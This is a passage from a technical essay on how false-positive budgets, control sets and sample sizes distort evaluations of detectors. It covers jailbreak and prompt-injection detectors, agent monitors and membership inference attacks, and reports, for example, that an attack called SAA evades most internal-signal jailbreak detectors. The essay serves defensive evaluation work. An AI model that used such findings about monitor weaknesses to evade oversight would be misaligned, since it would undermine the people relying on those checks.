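|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0% → 11.4% | 0% → 0.2% | 0.2% → 100% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| GradSafe | 0% → 81.2% | 0% → 0.8% | 0% → 1.2% | 9.8% → 29.8% |
| HiddenDetect | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 1.8% |
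| Linear probe | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 46.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 25.2% → 25.2% |

At a 1% false-positive budget, SAA defeats almost every detector that uses the model's internal signals. At 5%, it still defeats most of them, but three of the sixteen combinations of internal detector and model catch between 47% and 100% of SAA attacks. The budget does not change the results for windowed perplexity, which responds to the improbable text at the end of the prompt.

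Similar zeros in this table can have different causes. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 is 0.090, so it usually scores SAA prompts below harmless ones. Tehabsim and colleagues call this a ranking failure, and no acceptable budget can fix it. They call MTK's miss on Llama-2 an operating-point failure, because MTK ranks most SAA prompts above most harmless ones but not above the threshold. A slightly larger budget fixed this miss. MTK's miss on Llama-3, where its AUROC is 0.918, is also an operating-point failure, but they describe it as stable, meaning that small changes in the threshold do not fix it.

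Operating-point failures are common in their data. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 combinations had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. Leaving out SAA reduces the count only to 9, and the Zulu family accounts for 8 of those.

### What an average over families hides

With twelve equally weighted attack families, a change from undetected to fully detected in one family raises the average by only 8.3 percentage points. On Llama-2, MTK's average was 57.0% at the 5% budget. The jump in SAA detection between realized false-positive rates of 5.4% and 7.6% would by itself raise that average to 64.4%. A reader who saw only those two averages would reasonably conclude that the detector had become slightly better at detecting every family.

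On Mistral, MTK's average rose 45 points between the two budgets, and SAA accounted for about 8 of those points. The average for the other eleven families rose from about 17% to 57%, so the overall rise described the typical family reasonably well but SAA very poorly.

A single attack family can also determine which detector has the higher average. At the 1% budget on Llama-2, windowed perplexity averaged 17.1% and MTK 12.5%, but nearly half of the windowed perplexity figure came from catching every SAA prompt. Without SAA, MTK leads, with an average of about 13.6% over the remaining eleven families, compared with about 9.6% for windowed perplexity.

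### A jump caused by ordinary behaviour

Detection can also jump when a detector counts occurrences of a pattern that some honest people show by chance. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) simulated cheating in academic peer review. Reviewers at large computer science conferences bid on the papers they want to review. Two strangers can agree online to bid on each other's submissions and give them inflated scores. The simulated conference had 6,000 submissions and 9,000 reviewers, 5% of whom colluded.

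Naive colluders bid on their partner's paper. Camouflaged colluders hide that bid among bids on similar papers. Colluders in a ring of three or more each bid on the next member's paper, so no two people bid on each other's. A combined strategy uses a ring, camouflage, and manipulation of the system that matches reviewers to papers by topic.

Xing and Brian tested four kinds of detector and reported the best F1 any of them reached at each budget. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged reviewers who are colluders) and recall (the share of colluders who are flagged).

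| False-positive budget | Naive | Camouflaged | Ring | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.079 | 0.127 |
| 2% | 0.156 | 0.322 | 0.079 | 0.158 |
| 5% | 0.156 | 0.322 | 0.110 | 0.216 |
| 10% | 0.567 | 0.551 | 0.145 | 0.228 |
| 20% | 0.567 | 0.551 | 0.158 | 0.221 |

The naive strategy appears harder to detect than the combined strategy at a 5% false-positive budget, but it is much easier to detect at 10%.

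The jump comes from the detector that counts mutual bids, meaning pairs of reviewers who bid on each other's papers. In the simulation, 6.8% of honest reviewers have at least one mutual bid by coincidence. Flagging everyone with a mutual bid would exceed a 5% budget, so the threshold has to be higher, and the detector then misses most naive colluders. Once the budget exceeds 6.8%, the detector can flag every reviewer who has a mutual bid.

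The restriction is severe. Xing and Brian report that at the 5% budget, this detector caught 10% of naive colluders with a precision of 36%, which implies that it flagged only about 0.9% of honest reviewers. At the 10% budget, an F1 of 0.567 implies that it caught roughly nine in ten naive colluders. Moving the nominal budget from 5% to 10% raised the false-positive rate from about 0.9% to 6.8%, and no rate in between was available.

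The finding about the combined strategy depends much less on the budget. The best F1 against it is at or below 0.228 at every budget, because a ring contains no mutual bids to count at any threshold. At the 5% budget, extending the search to bid loops of three raised the F1 against three-person rings from 0.032 to 0.248, but extending it to loops of four lowered the score to 0.144, because 18% of honest reviewers belong to a loop of four or fewer.

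The reviewers are simulated because no conference publishes the bids. The 6.8% depends on how Xing and Brian modelled honest bidding, so the jump could fall at a different budget in a real conference. A different proportion of colluders would also change the F1 scores. But the explanation does not depend on either number. When a detector looks for a pattern that a certain share of innocent people show, a budget just below that share can make a crude attack look sophisticated.

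At the 5% budget in this study, the detector of unusual bids had an F1 of only 0.127 against the combined strategy because it found just 6.8% of those colluders. But it accused no honest reviewers. A conference organizer might prefer a few reliable accusations to a longer list with many mistakes.

### When the attack is itself a classifier

This distinction between average and confident success is central to how researchers evaluate privacy attacks. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record, such as a medical scan, was in a model's training data. The attack gives each record a score and labels it a member if the score is above a threshold. Its true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly labels, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. The strongest attack is therefore the one with the highest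 true-positive rate, whereas the strongest jailbreak is the one with the lowest detection rate.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the practice of judging these attacks at very low false-positive rates. Earlier researchers had mostly used the AUROC or balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct guesses when half the records are members. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first exposes anyone.

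A real attack shows the same problem. The loss attack labels a record as a member if the model's loss (a measure of its error) on that record is low, on the assumption that models make smaller errors on records they were trained on. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection and held back another 25,000 as non-members. The attack's balanced accuracy was about 60%, but it identified 0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%.

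This happens because the model classifies some easy pictures well whether or not it has seen them, so they fill the top of the attack's ranking. The guess "member" was right only 48% of the time for the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, while the guess "non-member" was right every time for the 1% with the highest loss. The loss attack is good at identifying records that were *not* in the training data, and its average accuracy comes largely from those records.

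To correct for easy records, Carlini and colleagues built the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. They trained 256 models on random halves of the data, so that each picture was in the training set of half the models. For each picture, they fitted one normal distribution to the confidence of the models that had seen it and another to the confidence of those that had not. The attack's score is the ratio

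$$\Lambda = \frac{p(c \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{p(c \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)},$$

where $c$ is the target model's confidence in the correct label, on a log-odds scale, and $p$ is the normal density. An easy picture gets high confidence under both distributions, so its ratio stays near 1. A result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, motivates the design: if the distributions are known exactly, thresholding the likelihood ratio gives the highest true-positive rate possible at any given false-positive rate.

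They then compared LiRA with earlier attacks. Two of these, by Sablayrolles and colleagues and by Watson and colleagues, also adjusted for each record's difficulty, though more simply. Another, by Long and colleagues, picked out unusual records and made no confident guesses about the rest. These are the results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
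| Loss attack | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Watson and colleagues | 59.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Ranking the four earlier attacks in the table by true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. The attack by Long and colleagues has the lowest accuracy of the four because it makes no confident prediction on most records, and it has the highest true-positive rate at 0.1% for the same reason. At 0.001%, it falls behind two of the others, so the ranking can change even between two low false-positive rates.

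The reversal between 0.1% and 0.001% is weak evidence, though, because a budget of 0.001% allows only two or three false positives even over all ten repetitions of the experiment. LiRA comes first in every column, so the choice of measure changed only the ranking of the earlier attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend showing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, with the true-positive rate at one low budget as an optional summary.

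### What researchers report now

Later comparisons have found the same kind of disagreement. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) studies an attacker who has no examples from some of the training data's categories. At low false-positive rates, an attack that uses quantile regression to estimate a separate threshold for each record clearly wins across the data sets. By AUROC, there is no clear winner overall, and a rival attack, RMIA, wins on CIFAR-10.

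The most extreme example comes from *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026). The LeakBoost attack generates an image that produces nearly the same internal activations as the record in question, then passes that image to an existing membership test. For the image classifier AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-100, LeakBoost had a lower AUROC (0.653) than three of the four attacks in the comparison. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 30.5% of members, while none of the other four identified more than 1.6%.

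Those two LeakBoost figures are consistent if the attack identifies about 30% of members and does little better than guess about the rest, which would give an AUROC of about 0.65. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, LeakBoost identified only 3.4% of members, so most of its advantage lies between 0.1% and 1%. Kravchik Taub and colleagues had also chosen its settings, on separate data, to maximize the partial AUROC up to 1%, so it should do better in that region than its overall AUROC suggests. On another classifier, ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, LeakBoost came last both by AUROC and at a false-positive rate of 1%, so the two measures do not always conflict.

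Reporting practice has moved toward low false-positive rates but has not settled on one. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1% alongside the AUROC, when the test set is large enough to estimate them. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) reports the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, along with AUROC and accuracy. In *ImpMIA*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) judge attacks at low false-positive rates and observe that those with access to a model's internal parameters still lagged behind the best attacks that use only its outputs.

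*Res-MIA* (2026) follows the older practice of using AUROC as its main measure, on the grounds that the threshold may vary between deployments. It also reports the false-positive rate at which each attack identifies 80% of members, which is 38% and 45% for the two baseline attacks. An attacker who wrongly accuses about two in five non-members learns very little about any individual, so these figures describe only average success. Varying thresholds are a reason to report several budgets, but they don't explain why rates near 40% should be included.

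Using the same low false-positive rate is not enough to make results from different papers comparable. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, ran LiRA against classifiers with the same architecture and training images, but varied how they altered the images during training. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 19.56% of members when they used no alterations and 0.18% when they combined all their techniques. That hundredfold difference is much larger than the gaps between most attacks in the CIFAR-10 table. To rank attacks, researchers have to use the same target model as well as the same budget.

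### Whether confident success picks out the same records

A true-positive rate of 2% at a very low false-positive rate suggests that a small group of people is exposed, but different attacks may expose different groups. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) measures the overlap between the members that different attacks identify, using Jaccard similarity (the number of records both attacks identify, divided by the number that at least one identifies). The overlap shrinks as the false-positive rate falls.

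Part of that growth would occur even if the attacks were unrelated. Two attacks that each flag a random 1% of members would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.5%, and at 10% each it would be about 5%. Still, because the overlap is low at strict budgets, an audit with one attack can miss records that another attack would identify with confidence. The paper therefore recommends using several different attacks.

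Results for a single attack can also change when someone retrains the model. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports on 128 language models trained on different random halves of about 16.8 million text samples, so each sample was in the training data of about 64 models. The attack's chance of identifying a sample as a member when it was one averaged 54.3%, with many samples far above or below that. For individual samples, the guess often changed from one model to the next. An attack can thus identify a steady share of members at a given budget while identifying different members after each training run.

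## How the choice of harmless examples changes the budget actually spent

A false-positive budget of 5% allows alarms on 5% of a particular set of harmless examples. The same threshold can flag 1% of one set and 40% of another, so the budget has no meaning unless the evaluator specifies the set.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured such differences for four detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads, such as an email. Three are published classifiers, and the fourth is Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model that judges whether an input contains an injection. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 harmless prompts, then used the same threshold on three other harmless sets.

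| Detector | Prompts that set the threshold | Harmless prompts from a jailbreak collection | Harmless emails and tables | Harmless prompts with trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 1.0% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 1.0% | 19.6% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 1.0% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

All four detectors have a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, but of the 778 emails and tables, ProtectAI-v2 flagged about 309 and the chat model about one. ProtectAI-v2 had the lowest false-positive rate on the jailbreak collection and the highest on the other two new sets, so which detector raises the most false alarms depends on the choice of harmless examples.

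ProtectAI-v2's threshold was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, because 99% of its scores on the calibration prompts fell below that value. A harmless email had to look only slightly suspicious to exceed it. Easy harmless examples generally produce a low threshold, which then causes too many false positives on harder ones.

### Four kinds of control

| Controls | Typical examples | What the false-positive rate measures | Likely fault if they set the threshold |
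|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Messages from real chatbot users | How often the detector would interrupt similar users | Rare kinds of harmless request barely affect it |
| Curated instructions | Clean requests, maths problems, coding exercises | Alarms on clear, well-formed requests | Too low for real traffic |
| Hard harmless examples | Questions about security, prompts with alarming words | Whether the subject or vocabulary alone triggers an alarm | Too high for real traffic, so the detector misses more attacks |
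| Matched controls | The same situation as an attack, without the harmful act | Whether the detector responds to the harm itself | Too high for real traffic, so the detector misses more attacks |

Very low false-positive rates often come from tests on curated sets of harmless examples. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports a rate of 0.08% for its detector on user queries. These queries come from five collections of maths problems, coding tasks, science questions and general instructions, and few of the queries resemble attacks.

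False-positive rates also differ between curated sets. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that HERALD, a detector that follows signs of harm through a model's layers, flagged 5.3% of general instructions from the Alpaca collection on one Llama model, but none of the coding or grade-school maths prompts. The average over seven collections was 1.2%, and adding similar maths collections would lower it without any change to the detector.

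Harmless examples that researchers build themselves can be easier still. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) tests a scanner for malicious add-ons to AI agents. The scanner flagged none of 270 harmless add-ons, which the researchers had generated to contain no malicious behaviour. They point out that real add-ons routinely run other programs and connect to the network, and that a collection from real installations would be a harder test.

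Matched controls can expose a detector that recognizes only the setting of an attack. In the prompt-injection part of their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues started from 947 agent records in which a malicious instruction had already reached the agent. They continued each record in up to three ways: two in which the agent carries out the instruction, and a harmless one in which it refuses and finishes the user's task. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, because the malicious instruction appears in both harmful and harmless records. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99. The content monitors could have scored very well if the harmless records had contained no malicious instruction.

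Whether a harmless control set is easy also depends on the detector. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections whose designers capped its false-positive rate at 0.1% on validation data. One version flagged 6% of the harmless text in the test set, sixty times the cap. Most of those false alarms came from yes-or-no reading questions and from Dolly, a public collection of curated instructions. Dolly prompts are easy, however, for the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues studied.

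### Thresholds from Dolly, applied to real users

The detection rates that earlier sections quote from Tehabsim and colleagues use thresholds set on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. The researchers also set thresholds on 200 Dolly prompts, again at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, and tested them on 500 ToxicChat prompts. MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5% on Dolly prompts held back from calibration but was between 11.6% and 27.2% on ToxicChat.

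| Detector, Dolly threshold | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed within the budget. The result was the same on the WildChat conversations, where 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%.

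MTK and the linear probe give Dolly prompts lower scores than they give real users' prompts, so the 95th percentile of the Dolly scores is too low a threshold for real users. Some WildChat users do attempt jailbreaks, but removing prompts with explicit signs of an attempt changed the false-positive rates very little. The small calibration set doesn't explain the high rates either, because calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower false-positive rate than calibrating it on Dolly.

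Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the false-positive rates back near 5% but greatly reduced detection. MTK's average detection rate over the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. GradSafe's fell from 75.4% to 35.0% on Mistral. HiddenDetect's rose from 3.7% to 9.4% on Mistral because its Dolly threshold had been too strict. An evaluator who reported only the Dolly results could truthfully claim that MTK catches 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 at a 5% budget, but a chatbot with users like ToxicChat's would not get that detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate.

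Real traffic is a better source of thresholds. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly. An evaluator can check whether the choice of collection matters by repeating the calibration on a second one. Karne did this with prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large set of real conversations, and reports that the results held.

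### What exchangeability guarantees

A threshold stays within its false-positive budget on later harmless examples when those examples and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the joint distribution of their scores. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach error guarantees to a model's outputs, relies on the same condition.

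The guarantee follows from counting. Take $n$ calibration scores and one new harmless score, with no ties. If they are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. It beats the $k$-th highest calibration score exactly when it is among the top $k$ of all $n+1$ scores, so a threshold at the $k$-th highest calibration score gives

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

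With 200 calibration prompts, a threshold at the tenth-highest score gives an expected false-positive rate of 10/201, just under 5%. A threshold at the eleventh-highest score leaves exactly 5% of the calibration prompts above it, but its expected rate is 11/201, or about 5.5%. These rates don't depend on the detector or the shape of the score distribution.

This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn, so the rate from a single set of 200 prompts can differ from it by several points by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues put the one-sided 95% limit for this variation at about 9%. Sixteen of the twenty ToxicChat rates in the table exceed 9%, and most stay above the limit after correction for multiple comparisons. Chance therefore cannot explain the overspending, and the assumption that Dolly and ToxicChat are exchangeable fails.

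Several things break it:

- The later examples come from a different source, or from the same source after its users have changed their habits.
- The detector already knows the calibration source. MTK and the linear probe use other Dolly prompts as harmless references, which may lower their scores on new Dolly prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no such references and still exceeded 12% on every model.
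- The calibration set contains many messages from a few conversations, while later messages come from new ones.
- The evaluator inspects the highest-scoring controls and throws out those that look suspicious, but nobody does the same to later traffic. The threshold then comes out too low.

Even when exchangeability holds, it guarantees only the overall false-positive rate. If one harmless request in ten concerns computer security, a detector that flags 32% of those requests and 2% of the rest still has an overall rate of exactly 5%. The guarantee also does not cover how well the detector catches attacks, so even a detector that assigns random scores will stay within its false-positive budget.

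### When two detectors have spent different amounts

Suppose two detectors both aim for a 5% false-positive rate, but one flags 3% of the harmless examples in the test and the other flags 8%. Detectors A and B from the two-normal model show how misleading it can be to compare two such detectors.

| | TPR at 3% FPR | TPR at 8% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 79% |
| B | 58% | 72% |

A is better at both false-positive rates. But if A's actual rate is 3% and B's is 8%, the evaluator sees 60% for A and 72% for B, and concludes that B is better by 12 points.

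Adding and subtracting B's detection rate at 3% splits this raw gap in two. With $f_A$ and $f_B$ for the false-positive rates actually reached,

$$\text{TPR}_B(f_B) - \text{TPR}_A(f_A) = \underbrace{\text{TPR}_B(f_B) - \text{TPR}_B(f_A)}_{\text{budget part}} + \underbrace{\text{TPR}_B(f_A) - \text{TPR}_A(f_A)}_{\text{ranking part}}.$$

The budget part is 72 − 58 = 14 points, which B gained because it raised more false alarms. The ranking part is 58 − 60 = −2 points, which is the difference between the detectors at the same false-alarm rate. The split depends on the rate chosen for the comparison. At 8%, the ranking part is −7 points and the budget part is 19, but the total is still 12.

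*Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a decomposition of this kind to study programs that clean training data. The budget is the number of images the program removes, and a false positive is a clean image it removes. The program sorts images into groups by how likely they are to be mislabelled or corrupted. Using four groups instead of three appeared to be a large improvement, because the average number of false positives fell from 7,389 to 2,054.

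But the four-group version also removed far fewer images. When Chen and colleagues made it remove as many as the three-group version, it produced about 7,560 false positives, slightly more than the three-group version. The smaller budget therefore reduced false positives by about 5,506, while the change in ranking added about 171, which together give the apparent reduction of 5,335.

| Share of images corrupted | Budget part of the gap | Ranking part of the gap |
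|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 100.6% | −0.6% |
| 20% | 100.8% | −0.8% |
| 40% | 117.6% | −17.6% |

A budget part above 100% means that the smaller budget hid a worse ranking. Some differences remain even after budgets are matched, because the rankings themselves differ. With 40% of the images corrupted, the two-group version had to remove 80.3% of the clean images to find as many corrupted ones as the three-group version normally did, while the four-group version had to remove only 14.3%. The study used artificially corrupted images and one family of cleaning programs, so its percentages don't apply to safety detectors, but the arithmetic does.

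The jailbreak detectors supply a case of their own. These are the results for Llama-2, with false-positive rates measured on ToxicChat in both columns.

| Detector | Threshold from Dolly: FPR, TPR | Threshold from ToxicChat: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6%, 96.5% | 5.4%, 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8%, 95.4% | 4.0%, 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8%, 77.5% | 4.4%, 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8%, 62.0% | 4.4%, 48.8% |
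| Windowed perplexity | 16.2%, 34.3% | 6.0%, 25.2% |

With thresholds set on Dolly, MTK ranks first, 19 points ahead of GradSafe, but produces three times as many false positives on real prompts. With thresholds set on ToxicChat, MTK ranks third, 13 points behind GradSafe. Its false-positive rate is then only slightly higher than GradSafe's, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain its deficit.

The Dolly ranking is calculated correctly, and MTK might well be the better choice for a service whose users write like the contributors to Dolly. It would be a mistake to read the ranking as a comparison at a 5% false-positive rate for any other service.

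### Injection detectors on easy and hard prompts

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests prompt-injection detectors on easy and hard harmless controls. The easy ones are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same sources as the harmless training data. The 1,472 hard ones discuss subjects such as security or the hidden instructions given to chatbots, without trying to manipulate anything. A typical example is a request for help writing chatbot instructions that resist hijacking. Shire and Kim selected 872 of the hard controls by topic from public collections and wrote the other 600 themselves. Two annotators judged whether 200 of the prompts were harmless and agreed on 199.

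The researchers trained two language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, as detectors, five times each. They also trained a simpler classifier based on word frequencies. They measured false-positive rates for all three at the same score cutoff of 0.5.

| Detector | In-distribution | Hard, from public collections | Hard, written for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
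| Word frequencies | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

With in-distribution controls and a 1% budget, DeBERTa detects 98.4% of attacks and DistilBERT detects 96.3%. Shire and Kim also report the partial AUROC for false-positive rates below 10%, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1. On this measure, DistilBERT scores higher, with 0.937 against 0.850 for DeBERTa. This looks like the kind of reversal that changing the budget can produce on a fixed set of controls.

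Shire and Kim do not name the harmless examples behind the partial AUROC, but their figures rule out the in-distribution ones. On those, DeBERTa catches 98.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, so it catches at least that many at every rate from 1% to 10%. Its average from 0% to 10% would then be at least 0.886, even if it caught nothing below 1%. The reported value is only 0.850, so the calculation must involve other harmless examples, most likely the hard ones. The two results therefore use different harmless examples, which may be the only reason their rankings differ.

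A separate test, for which Shire and Kim do name the controls, supports the same conclusion. They looked for thresholds that would flag at most 5% of the hard prompts, using those prompts' labels, which a deployed detector would not have. DistilBERT met this budget while catching 78.9% of attacks, but DeBERTa had no threshold that met it and caught at least half. On in-distribution controls, both catch more than 99% of attacks at a 5% budget. The paper's figures for DeBERTa at a 10% budget on the hard prompts are difficult to reconcile with one another, so it is unclear which detector catches more attacks at that budget.

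Shire and Kim also found no threshold that gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the hard prompts from public collections. This was true for all three detectors in all five training runs. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest average false-positive rate on the hard prompts was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-frequency classifier and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

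Moving the threshold helps so little because many of the hard prompts, though harmless, score as high as the most confidently detected attacks. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 62.8% of the hard prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the high-scoring group lets many attacks through. The 10% limit is the researchers' own reference value. A looser limit would be achievable, but a stricter one, which many services would want, is even harder to meet.

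Even "hard harmless prompts" is too vague a description of a control set, because results can differ widely between sets that fit it. When Shire and Kim added 419 hard examples of their own to DeBERTa's training data, its false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on those from public collections. Testing on the first set alone would have missed the false positives that remained on the second.

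The choice of set also changes which of two existing products flags more harmless prompts. At its default threshold, ProtectAI's detector flagged 8.3% of the hard prompts from public collections and 41.0% of those written for the test. Llama Guard 3-1B, a general safety classifier, flagged 23.7% of the first set and 9.7% of the second.

### Do matched and hard controls exaggerate false alarms?

An operator could fairly object that few users ask about hijacking chatbots, so a false-positive rate of 31% on such prompts greatly overstates the false alarms in deployment. As a point about forecasting, this is correct. If a share $q$ of harmless traffic resembles the hard controls and the rest resembles the easy ones, the overall rate is

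$$\text{FPR}_{\text{traffic}} = (1-q)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{easy}} + q\,\text{FPR}_{\text{hard}}.$$

DeBERTa's false-positive rate is 1.2% on easy harmless prompts and 31.4% on hard ones, so its overall rate is 1.5% if one harmless prompt in a hundred is hard, 4.3% if one in ten is, and 16% if half are. The overall rate would stay within a 5% budget until about one prompt in eight was hard. Shire and Kim warn that their rates do not predict rates in deployment unless one knows how common the language in the hard prompts is, which they do not estimate. Their easy controls are also machine-made paraphrases rather than live traffic, so these totals are only illustrations.

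The hard controls are still useful despite this objection, because they test a separate ability, which is telling harm from a harmless discussion of it. Ordinary traffic is a poor test of that ability. If a sample of 1,000 ordinary prompts includes ten hard ones, a detector that blocks a third of the hard ones adds about three false alarms, too few to stand out in the total. But the people who write such prompts would notice being blocked a third of the time, and on a service that teaches computer security they might be most of the users.

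Some detectors also receive almost nothing but look-alikes, such as a safety monitor that reviews only what an earlier filter has flagged. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the task is to decide whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. One text-matching method wrongly joined 0.0% of random pairs of unrelated companies, but 4.6% of unrelated pairs whose names shared a distinctive word. In practice, a low-compute first stage discards the random pairs, so the second stage receives only names that already look alike. For the safety monitor, too, hard controls are more realistic than ordinary traffic, which gives a misleadingly low false-positive rate.

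A threshold set on one kind of harmless record can produce a different false-positive rate on another. Every harmless record in the prompt-injection part of Pramod and colleagues' benchmark contains a malicious instruction that the agent refused, whereas most records from a working agent would contain none. If a monitor gives those refusal records higher scores than uneventful ones, a threshold that flags 10% of them will flag a far smaller share of harmless records in deployment. The operator would then use only part of the false-positive budget and miss attacks that a lower threshold would catch.

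## How small samples and tied scores limit the budgets that can be tested

With 500 controls, a 1% budget allows five false alarms. The evaluator has only those five prompts to judge whether the detector stays within the budget, and another 500 controls from the same source could easily have produced two false alarms or nine.

Five false alarms in 500 give an observed false-positive rate of 1%, but the 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. At the upper end, five or fewer alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the lower end, five or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. A detector that appears to meet a 1% budget exactly may therefore have a true false-positive rate as low as about a third of the budget or more than twice the budget.

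The interval's width relative to the rate depends mostly on the number of alarms. A 5% budget allows 25 alarms among the same 500 controls, and the interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.3%. Measuring a 1% rate with the same relative precision takes about 2,500 controls.

An evaluator who only needs to know whether the rate is too high can use a one-sided limit. With $x$ alarms among $n$ controls, the 95% upper limit is the rate $U$ that solves

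$$\sum_{j=0}^{x} \binom{n}{j}\, U^j (1-U)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

*Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) applied this limit to published results for intrusion detectors. One detector flagged 2 of 442 harmless records (0.45%), but its upper limit is 1.42%, so the test does not rule out a rate above 1%. Another flagged 12 of 6,000 (0.2%), and its upper limit of 0.32% would satisfy a budget of 1% but not one of 0.1%.

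Both limits assume that the records are independent and that nobody adjusted the detector after seeing the test results. The study behind the 1.42% figure describes such adjustments, so Fernández-Barrios and colleagues treat that limit as hypothetical. They also point out that a limit above the budget does not prove that the detector exceeds the budget, because the test may be too small.

### When a detector raises no false alarms

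If a detector's true false-positive rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent controls produce no alarm is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ (the rule of three).

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) applies the rule to one of its fraud detectors. The benchmark covers fraud involving AI agents that make payments, and this detector looks for suspicious plans in an agent's stated reasoning. It raised no alarms on 80 harmless samples, which a model had written without seeing the patterns the detector searches for. Three divided by 80 is 3.75%, so Srivastava and Paul report a rate of at most 3.8% instead of zero. The true rate could be within a 1% budget or nearly four times that budget. By the same rule, the scanner for agent add-ons that flagged none of 270 harmless examples could still flag about 1.1% of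 similar ones.

Percentages with several decimal places can hide very small counts. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tests detectors of coordinated reconnaissance, in which many client identities each send a few ordinary requests that together reveal how a service works. It reports false-positive rates of 0.625% and 1.25%, which are one and two alarms in 160 harmless runs. At the largest population size, one detector caught 85.7% of attacks and raised no false alarms. Only 40 of the harmless runs were that size, so the upper limit on the detector's false-positive rate at that size is about 7%.

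The table shows how many controls it takes to show, with 95% confidence, that a detector's rate is within a budget.

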